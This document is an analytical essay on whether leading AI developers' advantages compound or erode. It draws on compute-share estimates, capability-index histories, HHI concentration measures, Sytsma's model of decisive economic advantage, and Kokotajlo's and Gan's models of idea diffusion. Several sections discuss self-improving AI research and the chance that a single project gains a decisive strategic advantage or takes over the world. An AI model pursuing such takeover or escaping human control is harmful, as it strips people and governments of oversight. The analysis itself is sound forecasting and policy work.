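The function f_h gives the amount of computation a developer can buy with i dollars, and f_a gives the performance p of the resulting model. Both functions improve over time. The access effect is that a given performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which helps the biggest spenders too.

Suppose the leader spends eight times as much as a follower, efficiency doubles every year, and each doubling of effective compute adds one point of performance. The follower starts at 0 and the leader at 3, because eight is three doublings. After three years the follower is at 3 and the leader is at 6. The follower can now do everything the leader could do at the start, but the gap is still 3 points. If the leader also doubles its spending each year while the follower's stays the same, the leader reaches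 9 and the gap doubles to 6.

Suppose that improvement beyond 8 is of no use to customers, and both developers keep their spending constant. The leader reaches 8 in the fifth year and the follower in the eighth, after which their models are equally useful. Such a ceiling is the clearest case in which the access effect wins. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, where accuracy passed 99% in the early 2000s and left little to gain from a better program. Returns that diminish quickly have a similar effect even without a hard limit.

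The performance effect matters more when customers keep finding uses for better models, and most of all when the models compete directly. A trading program that is slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit, and a slightly better legal argument can win the whole case. In these areas, the leader may keep winning long after its models have become only slightly better than its rivals'.

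The OpenRouter data suggest that programming is still a long way from a ceiling. Zhang and colleagues estimated θ at 3.0 for programming and only 0.5 for trivia, where customers seem to have little use for a smarter model. Across all uses, θ fell from 3.2 before May 2025 to 2.6 afterwards. This could be an early sign that customers are becoming easier to satisfy, but it is hard to tell because sales had also become concentrated in a few frontier versions of similar capability.

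Even when performance reaches a ceiling, switching costs can keep customers with the leader. Pilz and colleagues point to Google, which built its chatbot into its search engine and office software.

The basic version of their argument also assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone benefits equally from new methods. Neither assumption fits the AI industry well. The largest developers have increased their spending much faster than most others, and they have become more secretive. OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. If the leader keeps a better training method to itself, only the leader gets the performance effect, and the access effect is delayed until others rediscover the method, hire someone who knows it or learn it from the finished model.

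## The case that a few large developers stay level

Large developers can quickly copy one another's methods, but small start-ups lack the chips to use those methods at full scale. People who hold the middle view therefore expect the top few developers to widen their lead over everyone else but not over one another.

### How many frontier developers the market can support

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives the main economic reason to expect only a few large developers. It studies foundation models, general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Training the base model is a large fixed cost, adapting it to a particular field adds a smaller one, and answering each request costs relatively little. Developers with many customers therefore have lower costs per sale (economies of scale). They can also sell the same base model for editing text, checking code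 and giving health advice (economies of scope).

A simple formula shows how fixed costs limit the number of developers:

n = m·M / F

Suppose the market's annual revenue is $100 billion, half of it is left after the cost of serving customers, and each developer must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support five equal developers. If the spending each developer needs triples every year while revenue only doubles, there is room for three developers after one year, two after two years and one after three. If both triple, there is still room for five.

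Korinek and Vipra thought it was unclear whether costs or the market would grow faster. In 2026 the market seems to have kept up, since the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at least as fast as their spending on compute. But we can't tell from this whether a third or fourth developer can cover its costs.

Competition also affects m. In November 2024, when users compared two models' answers to the same request, OpenAI's best model had only about a 58% chance of beating Anthropic's, then ranked fourth. If products are this similar, buyers choose the cheapest and prices fall towards the cost of serving each request. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to it. Developers in such a market have nothing left over to pay for the next model, so some eventually have to drop out. Margins seem to have improved a lot since 2024, if Dylan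 Patel's figures for Anthropic are right.

Korinek and Vipra worried that AI might follow the path of the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, until one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. AI has similar economies of scale, and its customers are also slow to switch. But network effects are much weaker in AI, because a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins.

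New developers had also caught up. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk had founded one of them, xAI, in March 2023, and its Grok-2 model reached the top three within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra concluded that anyone willing to spend enough could compete at the frontier.

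xAI's later history makes it a weaker example. In 2026 the company, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. By June its best model was well behind the leaders'. Money got xAI to the frontier quickly but didn't keep it there.

### Shares of the world's compute

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five developers with the most compute (these two, xAI, and the AI labs of Google and Meta) probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, systems that choose social media posts and ads, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

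These shares depend on how long new chips take to install. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were working if installation takes three months, but 12 million if it takes six. The later estimates for the five developers, given in the opening section, add up to about 6.1 million. That is 38% of the larger total and 51% of the smaller one, so "less than half" is likely but not certain.

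The two leaders can therefore grow faster than the industry for some time by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI illustrated this with two firms that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share after *t* years is 20% × (4/3)^t. In the table, the world total starts at 100.

| Year | Two leaders | World | Leaders' share | Growth of everyone else's compute that year |
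|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 20% | |
| 1 | 80 | 300 | 27% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 320 | 900 | 36% | 2.6× |
| 3 | 1,280 | 2,700 | 47% | 2.4× |
| 4 | 5,120 | 8,100 | 63% | 2.1× |
| 5 | 20,480 | 24,300 | 84% | 1.3× |

Everyone else's compute still more than doubles each year until the fifth year, so smaller developers might not feel short of compute until quite late. In the sixth year, the leaders would need more compute than exists, and from then on they could grow only as fast as the world produces and installs chips. Epoch AI calculated that continuing to quadruple would require investment in chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

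The illustration isn't a forecast, and the limit could arrive earlier or later. The world's compute capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If it kept growing at that rate, two firms that kept quadrupling their compute would together hold 80% of it in a little over three years. The limit could come sooner because long-term contracts already cover much of the world's capacity, so the leaders may struggle to buy more.

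The calculation supports the first half of the middle view, that the leaders pull away from everyone else, but it doesn't show how the two firms divide their share. While spare compute is available, both can grow quickly without taking any from each other. Once they have most of it, neither can grow much faster than chip production without taking compute from the other, so a stable pair might become less stable.

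So far, the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute has narrowed. Anthropic's cloud computing bill was reportedly a little over 40% of OpenAI's in 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figure covers a whole year in which its spending was probably rising.

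### Who has led since 2022

Most of the dates below come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests into one score. It doesn't cover models from before 2023, so the first entry relies on ChatGPT's popularity.

| Date | Leader | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | OpenAI | Public use of ChatGPT |
| March 2023 to February 2024 | OpenAI | Capabilities index |
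| End of 2023 | OpenAI | Spending on generative AI (69%, including Microsoft's products) |
| February 2024, and June to September 2024 | Anthropic | Capabilities index |
| September 2024 to March 2025 | OpenAI | Capabilities index |
| March to April 2025 | Google | Capabilities index |
| April to November 2025 | OpenAI | Capabilities index |
| November to December 2025 | Google | Capabilities index |
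| December 2025 to June 2026 | OpenAI | Capabilities index |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic | Revenue from businesses |
| June 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic nearly level | Capabilities index |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Total annual revenue rate |

GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days. Epoch AI found that the 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, lasted a median of about seven weeks. The lead changed less often between companies than between models, because OpenAI often replaced its own model. From September 2024 to June 2026, OpenAI lost the top score only twice, each time to Google for about three weeks.

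The record therefore fits a persistent leader better than the short periods in first place suggest, but OpenAI's lead was usually small. The top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, OpenAI was about one month ahead of its nearest rival in December 2025, four months ahead in late April 2026 and about a week ahead in June. All these gaps are within or close to the margin of error. Claude Fable 5 scored 161 when Anthropic released it in June, one point above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, the news site ProPakistani reported. Epoch AI has since recalculated the scores, and GPT-5.5 Pro is now ahead by 0.3 points.

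The scores from June 2026 also show how far other developers were behind.

| Developer | Best score | Approximate time behind OpenAI | Compute at end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | | 1.74 million |
| Anthropic | 161.0 | 1 week | 1.19 million |
| Google | 155.1 | 5 months | 1.58 million |
| Meta | 154.6 | 6 months | 1.0 million |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 7 months | no comparable estimate |
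| Z.ai | 152.7 | 7 months | no comparable estimate |
| xAI | 148.9 | 11 months | 0.6 million |

If enough compute were all a developer needed to stay level, Google should have been much closer to OpenAI. Part of its gap comes from timing, because its best model dated from February and Anthropic's from June. The next major release could easily change the order. Still, the table shows two developers in front and many others several months behind, with Chinese companies ahead of xAI.

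Public opinion has changed more often than the index. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, from spring 2026, described how OpenAI had looked unstoppable until the previous autumn, when Google came to be seen as the leader. Anthropic replaced Google in the spring after its coding tool became popular, and OpenAI was catching up again within weeks. In the second half of the year, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was ahead on every measure. Anthropic earned more revenue, but its models compared less well with OpenAI's for part of the third quarter.

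Customers have reasons to keep the large developers level. Several business leaders told Axios that their IT departments were avoiding long commitments so they could switch suppliers, and several Wall Street banks were offering staff a choice of models. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic said a single dominant developer would be a bigger worry than competition between the two. These preferences help support a second supplier, but a large company probably doesn't need as many as six.

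### What measures of concentration leave out

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A market with one firm has an HHI of 10,000, and a market with five equal firms has an HHI of 2,000. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found an HHI of about 1,150 for use of models on OpenRouter in July 2026, where the largest supplier had 19%. The HHI for production of frontier models was only about 490 in 2025. Both figures suggest a competitive market. But OpenRouter handles a small and unusual part of AI use, and the production figure gives a rarely used model the same weight as one used in ChatGPT.

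Revenue gives a very different result. With Anthropic at $65 billion a year and OpenAI at about $40 billion, the HHI would be above 1,800 unless all other developers together earned at least $75 billion. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn combined, according to Epoch AI. The rest of the $75 billion would have to come mainly from companies such as Google and Microsoft.

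The choice of market matters just as much. The estimates in the table above give an HHI of about 2,200 if the market is the compute used by the top five developers. If the market is all the world's working AI compute, the same five firms contribute only about 330 to the HHI. People who disagree about whether AI is concentrated may simply be defining the market differently.

Akimitsu also calculated the HHI by country, which rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in 2025 and American ones 68, so by this count the two countries are close competitors. But Epoch AI found that every model to top the capabilities index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. The country figure also leaves out competition between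 firms within a country, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It would matter more if either government took control of its country's developers.

An HHI can't show links between competitors, such as Google's stake in Anthropic. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to map investments, supply deals and partnerships among 3,677 companies. The best-connected tenth of companies accounted for 80% of the relationships, and concentration has risen since late 2023 even though more companies have joined the network. The study counts relationships rather than money, so a small partnership can count as much as a huge chip order. The researchers think weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. However, they began their search with 36 large model providers, which may make those companies look more central than they are.

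None of these measures captures changes of leader. A market split equally between two firms has an HHI of 5,000 whether the firms overtake each other every month or divide the market peacefully for decades.

### If AI does the research

People did most of the research that has let AI developers overtake each other since 2022, and competition might not stay close once AI does that research. Korinek and Vipra called this possibility an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer with better internal models makes faster progress on its next ones. That developer could keep extending its lead as long as new improvements don't become too much harder to find.

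Between April and June 2026, Anthropic closed a gap of about four months with OpenAI. It might not have done so if that lead had been speeding up OpenAI's research. The capabilities index would probably be slow to show such an acceleration, because it mostly covers released models.

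## A model in which a lead can either grow or close

People who expect a lead to compound and people who expect it to erode mostly agree about which forces are at work, but not about which are stronger. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) puts those forces into one set of equations in which a lead can either grow or close. Tobias Sytsma, who works at RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, was writing about countries rather than companies. In his model, a leading bloc and a following bloc compete as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can, enters their economies.

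Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which feedback between AI capability, AI use and investment keeps widening the leader's economic lead, until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter. A shrinking lead doesn't count, however large it is, but a small one might if feedback keeps widening it. The term echoes Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but it concerns income rather than the power to coerce.

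Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, uses DeepSeek to explain why capability alone doesn't determine whether a lead grows or closes. A follower can match the leader's models through more efficient training and still have far fewer data centres and far fewer businesses using AI.

### The gaps and what drives them

The model tracks four gaps between the blocs. Each is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the blocs are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

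| Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|
| x, technology | How much a unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI does the work |
| z, deployment | How much AI adds to each bloc's human workforce |
| h, hardware | Chips, data centres and electricity for running AI |
| κ, capital | Other productive assets, such as factories |

A steady time lead keeps x constant only while growth is steady. If growth speeds up, x rises even when the follower stays exactly a year behind. The later leader-follower model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) is more complete in this respect because it defines both the time lag and the capability gap.

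The income gap y combines technology, deployment and capital:

y = 0.3·κ + 0.7·(x + z)

The 0.3 is capital's usual share of national income. Once the leader's initial advantages have faded, the other gaps change as follows:

dx/dt = λ_x·x + b·min(z, h)

dz/dt = λ_z·z + ρ·x − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = λ_h·h + μ·y

The three λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λ means the follower catches up through imitation, investment or later adoption. At −0.14, for example, a gap halves in about five years. Sytsma lets only λ_x be positive, which would mean that better AI speeds up research on the next AI.

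The other terms link the gaps. The leader learns from using AI at scale (b, which Sytsma writes as β), and better technology leads to wider use (ρ). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If deployment gets ahead of hardware, deployment slows (τ), and the leader learns only from the AI it has enough hardware to run.

### When the gap closes

Sytsma separates four cases, depending on how quickly investment responds to higher productivity and whether hardware is scarce.

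| | Enough hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | Technology and deployment determine whether the gap grows | Technology and hardware determine whether it grows |
| Slow capital | The same condition applies, but income takes longer to respond | Technology, hardware and capital all matter |

With fast capital and enough hardware, κ immediately rises to x + z, so y is also x + z. The gap closes if two conditions hold:

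λ_x + λ_z < 0 and λ_x·λ_z > b·ρ

Suppose λ_x and λ_z are both −0.2 and the technology and deployment gaps start out equal. If b and ρ are 0.1, both gaps halve about every seven years. If b and ρ are 0.3, both gaps double about every seven years, even though the follower copies as fast as before. Because the gaps are logarithms of the ratio between leader and follower, doubling a gap squares the ratio. A leader that starts with twice the follower's level of technology would therefore have about 4 times its level after seven years, 16 times after fourteen and 256 times after twenty-one.

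Slow capital adjustment doesn't change this result when hardware is plentiful. The capital gap moves 7–12% of the way towards the income gap each year, but it doesn't affect technology or deployment. The delay gives the follower more time before the income gap opens fully, but it doesn't stop the gap from growing.

When hardware is scarce, deployment can't run far ahead of it, and the hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap. With fast capital, the conditions for closing become:

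λ_x + λ_h + μ < 0 and λ_x·(λ_h + μ) > b·μ

A third condition, that τ exceeds λ_z, always holds because Sytsma assumes λ_z is negative. No test this simple exists for slow capital, because past income also affects the outcome through the capital it paid for. A pair of blocs can move between the four cases as hardware supply falls behind demand or catches up with it.

### Three routes to a widening gap

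The most direct route is AI that improves AI, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. If λ_x is positive, the product λ_x·λ_z is negative and can't exceed b·ρ, so the gap grows however little the leader learns from deployment.

On the second route, which he calls the development flywheel, the leader improves its technology by learning from deployment, and the better technology leads to wider use. This can widen a gap even if the follower steadily copies the leader, provided that b·ρ is greater than λ_x·λ_z.

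The third route, reinvesting income in hardware, is the closest to an AI company's reinvestment loop. The leader spends its extra income on hardware, uses the hardware to run more AI, and learns from running it. A hardware shortage slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead if the follower can't afford to expand as quickly.

Sytsma illustrated these possibilities with four sets of values. The final column below shows what the equations imply for the gaps in the long run with fast capital.

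| Scenario | λ_x | b | ρ | μ | Long-run gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Halves every 3 years |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | Halves every 32 years |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Doubles every 4.5 years |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Doubles every 5 years |

The "stable gap" closes only because hardware is scarce. With unlimited hardware it would grow, because b·ρ (0.08) exceeds λ_x·λ_z (about 0.02). Hardware scarcity also limits the development flywheel, whose gap would otherwise double every year.

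### The 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model for 20 simulated years. Every value within a range was equally likely.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λ_x | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research loses its value; forecasts of automated AI research |
| λ_z | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λ_h | −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times for chip factories and data centres |
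| μ | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI infrastructure spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP |
| b and ρ | 0 to 1 | No evidence available |

He also gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it gained extra ground in technology, deployment and hardware. He ran the model 500 times for each combination of head start and capital speed.

| Head start | Hundredfold income gap, fast capital | Hundredfold income gap, slow capital | Gap closing, fast capital | Gap closing, slow capital |
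|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% | 20% | 24% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% | 20% | 22% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% | 21% | 20% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% | 22% | 20% |

In all, 2,024 runs reached a hundredfold income gap that was still widening. If one country had a hundred times its rival's income and spent a tenth of one year's income on hardware, the rival would have to spend its entire income for ten years to match it.

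A longer head start made these extreme outcomes more common but had almost no effect on how often the gap was closing. This follows from the equations, in which doubling every initial gap doubles every later gap, so the size of a lead never determines whether it grows. We therefore can't use the model to estimate how big a lead has to be before it becomes self-sustaining.

In the remaining 28% of runs, the gap was growing but hadn't reached a hundredfold by year 20. The leader's income was then on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive economic advantages too in his full report, which is a very loose use of the word "decisive". In his shorter article, he reserves the term for the hundredfold cases.

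AI that improves AI was present in 1,942 of the hundredfold runs, or 96%. The other 82 reached that level by accumulation alone, 80 through hardware and 2 through the development flywheel. The median time to reach it was about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without, although some of the self-improving runs took only three years.

The flywheel was rare because hardware was limited. When λ_x is negative, about 86% of the possible draws satisfy b·ρ > λ_x·λ_z, so most of those gaps would grow if hardware were unlimited. In the runs, however, deployment soon exceeded the available hardware, and the outcome then depended on how fast income could buy more hardware.

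### Why the percentages aren't probabilities

The range for λ_x largely determines the main result. It extends further above zero than below, so about 62.5% of runs had self-improving AI by assumption. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5–6% of the others. Someone who thought self-improving AI had a one-in-four chance, but accepted everything else, would expect a hundredfold gap about 24% of the time instead of 51%. With a one-in-ten chance, the figure would be about 13%.

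The upper limit of 0.5 rests on weak foundations. Sytsma started from an estimate that AI software improves by about 1.4 log points a year, and supposed that automated research would make this four times as fast for the leader. He assumed that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives imitation:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

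If only a tenth survived, the limit would be 0.21. He also seems to have applied the result incorrectly. In the calculation, the leader gains a fixed number of log points each year, but λ_x multiplies the existing gap, so in the model the leader gains more each year as its lead grows. The two agree only when x is 1, which means the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as productive as the follower's. When x is above 1, the leader pulls away faster in the model than the calculation justifies.

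The equations also have no ceiling. Sytsma points out that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap could end up very large but finite instead of growing forever. Technology might also reach a ceiling like the one Pilz and colleagues described. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes earlier work by the same researchers comparing "meek" models, trained with a constant budget, to frontier models trained with exponentially growing budgets. On tests with a maximum score, the meek models eventually catch up, even though the difference in compute keeps growing. The hardware gap could therefore widen while the technology gap narrows, at least on those measures.

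Another strong assumption is that AI can perfectly replace human labour. If people still do much of the work, extra AI adds less to income and the feedback is weaker. Sytsma worked out the algebra for this case and concluded that a decisive advantage could still arise, though probably at a different speed. He also assumed the same fixed savings rate for both blocs. A follower that saw itself falling behind would probably save and invest more, as some countries have done in wartime, but the model doesn't include this response.

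Even a hundredfold income gap wouldn't necessarily give a country control over its rivals. Sytsma doesn't model alliances, military power or AI that escapes human control. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a think-tank study of the United States and China, argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might not always succeed.

### What the follower can do

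Sytsma took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and restarted each from the moment the leader first became five times richer. He then applied one of two policies for the rest of the 20 years. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions that make it harder for the leader to build data centres. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

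| Policy | Avoided a hundredfold gap, accumulation runs | Avoided a hundredfold gap, self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 30.1% | 3.0% |
| Denial, medium | 67.5% | 6.2% |
| Denial, strong | 92.8% | 11.5% |
| Containment, weak | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| Containment, medium | 14.5% | 0.6% |
| Containment, strong | 19.3% | 0.8% |

The contrast between 93% and 12% applies only to strong denial, and the 93% figure comes from just 80 or so runs. The low success rate against self-improving AI also depends on how powerful Sytsma made the policy. Strong denial lowers λ_x by 0.06, but positive values of λ_x go up to 0.5, and only about one in eight of them is below 0.06. So in most of these runs, AI continues to improve itself after the policy begins, and the gap keeps growing. In the model, a policy that slowed the leader's research more would succeed much more often.

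In the accumulation runs, denial reduces what the leader learns from deployment and how much hardware its income buys, and it speeds up the decay of the leader's technology and hardware leads. Even where strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 6.9 years, compared with 1.3 years when AI was improving itself.

Sytsma's main strategic conclusion is that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The runs with self-improving AI support this fairly well. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it began early, but its success rate fell quickly as the leader got richer. The accumulation runs give less support, because strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

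### From countries to companies

The equations can describe two AI companies, but the numbers would have to change. Methods probably spread much faster between companies than Sytsma assumed for countries. His fastest rate of diffusion halves a technology gap in about 2.3 years, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that a developer's lead in capability halved in 12 to 17 months. They measured test scores, which aren't the same as productivity, but the difference between the two rates is large.

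One reason a lead can close is that companies lose staff to each other. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, were leaving Google in the same week in June 2026. They take with them years of experience of what works, though not Google's chips.

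Companies can also reinvest much more heavily than countries. Sytsma's highest value of μ represents a country that spends 10% of its output on AI infrastructure, while Anthropic spent more than its revenue on compute in 2025. The table shows how much a leader would have to learn from deployment for its lead to grow when hardware is scarce and capital adjusts quickly. The values are illustrative, except for the faster diffusion rate, which is based on Zhang and colleagues' estimate.

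| Situation | λ_x | λ_h | μ | Lead grows if b is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two countries | −0.15 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Faster diffusion | −0.6 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 2.4 |
| Faster diffusion and heavier reinvestment | −0.6 | −0.25 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| The same, with outside capital for the follower | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Faster diffusion alone makes a growing lead very unlikely, since Sytsma's range for b stops at 1. Heavier reinvestment more than offsets the effect of faster diffusion. If μ rises to 0.25 in the third row, λ_h + μ is zero and any amount of learning makes the lead grow. This corresponds to β = 1 in the single-firm growth equation, where a company's size has no effect on its growth rate. Outside capital works against a growing lead, because a follower with willing investors can buy hardware its own income wouldn't cover.

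The leader can spend ahead of its income too. Forlini reported that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres as part of compute spending of up to $567 billion. That is nearly nine times the company's annual revenue rate in July 2026. In Sytsma's equations, by contrast, hardware responds only to the existing income gap.

Two companies also compete for the same customers and buy from many of the same suppliers. Customers who switch to a slightly better model would raise ρ, because each improvement in technology would bring a larger gain in use, partly by taking customers from the follower. The hardware gap depends on whom the shared suppliers choose to serve, and a rival's income can't fully determine that choice. A third company could fund the follower or supply it with chips, as Google does for Anthropic, but a model with only two blocs can't represent this.

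In the model, when a lead ends, it ends gradually as the follower catches up. But a company that still has the best technology can lose its lead much faster if the fixed compute bills Kahn described use up its money.

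## Does faster research lengthen or shorten a lead?

Nearly all the extreme outcomes in Sytsma's simulations came from AI that speeds up AI research. But if research speeds up everywhere, the company in front doesn't necessarily benefit. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argued that a general speed-up could make an ordinary lead decisive, but within a few months he had found a flaw in the argument.

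Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, started from Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country 30 years ahead of the rest in the industrial era could have conquered the world. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage as 30 years did then, and technology companies often have leads of about that size. A company would only have to keep its lead for a few years. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would get far enough ahead to take over the world if it chose to.

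He expected secrets to last long enough because research would speed up much more than spying would. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. The leader also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors or a parent company could support it, as DeepMind's parent was doing at the time. In his example, the lead narrows from a year to six months, and he equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At the research speeds he assumed, they would equal 5 to 50 years, and the lower end is well short of the 30 years he thought decisive.

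### Hoarded and shared ideas

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo explained that he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead measured in time. In his corrected model, several projects discover ideas, and the more ideas a project can use, the faster it works. A project can share a discovery with everyone or hoard it, leaving the others to find it themselves.

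If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the leader discovers more each year because it has more ideas. As in the earlier example of task lengths, the gap in ideas grows but the lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart.

Now suppose the leader discovers only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public research, which also helps the follower. Say the leader is 300 ideas ahead and each company gains about 100 ideas a year, so the lead is three years. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the follower needs only about four months to gain 300 ideas. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to hoard about 3,000 ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that that would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth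 century.

He was still worried about a takeoff in which a single company did about 30% of the strategically relevant research. He thought this would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. A little algebra shows why 30% is so different from 10%. Suppose the leader has a share *s* of the world's research capacity and hoards everything it finds, while everyone else publishes. Discoveries are proportional to research capacity multiplied by the number of ideas available. If *s* is below one half, the leader's stock of ideas eventually settles at this multiple of the follower's:

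R = (1 − s) / (1 − 2s)

| Leader's share of research capacity | Leader's ideas as a multiple of the follower's | Time lead if public ideas double every year | Time lead if everyone works ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.125 | 2 months | 6 days |
| 30% | 1.75 | 10 months | 1 month |
| 40% | 3 | 19 months | 2 months |
| 50% or more | No limit | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

If being 30 years ahead in the industrial era meant having about twice as much technology, a leader would need a third of the world's research capacity for an equivalent advantage. That is close to Kokotajlo's guess of 30%. The calculation assumes that the leader's secrets never get out, which underestimates followers' technology, and that nobody else keeps secrets, which overestimates it.

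A general speed-up shortens the time leads in the table but doesn't change the multiples. When a reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, Kokotajlo replied that it might. In that case, a general speed-up would neither help nor hurt the leader.

Another reader suggested that leaks and spying might not speed up as much as research. Kokotajlo agreed, but he wasn't sure this would stop the time lead from shrinking.

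### When ideas leak slowly

In Kokotajlo's model, shared ideas reach everyone at once and hoarded ones never leak. The economist Li Gan describes something in between in *Agreements Have a Clock*, published in November 2026. The follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month:

follower's speed = a + δ·G

Here *a* is the follower's own research, G is the gap, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In Gan's full model, *a* rises as the follower gets more compute and better models.

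Gan was studying two countries that might agree to pause AI development, so he wanted to know how long a leader could stand still before the follower caught up. If *a* is constant, the answer is:

T = ln(1 + δ·G/a) / δ

For example, suppose the follower starts 6 points behind and advances 1 point a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. δ is then about 13%.

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap | Monthly progress from own research | Monthly progress from diffusion |
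|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.00 |

The follower was six months behind when the leader stopped, but it needs twelve months to catch up because there is less and less left to copy.

Gan's own calibration gives a similar picture. A follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion and catches a halted leader in 12 months. Gan calculated the 81% rather than measuring it, taking the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and working out how much diffusion they would require. In the simpler version with constant speeds, a four-month lag would imply 94% and an eight-month lag 58%.

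A follower that relies more on its own research catches up sooner, even if it starts the same six months behind.

| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Follower's own research speed (leader = 1) | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| None | 1.00 (equal compute) | 4.4 |

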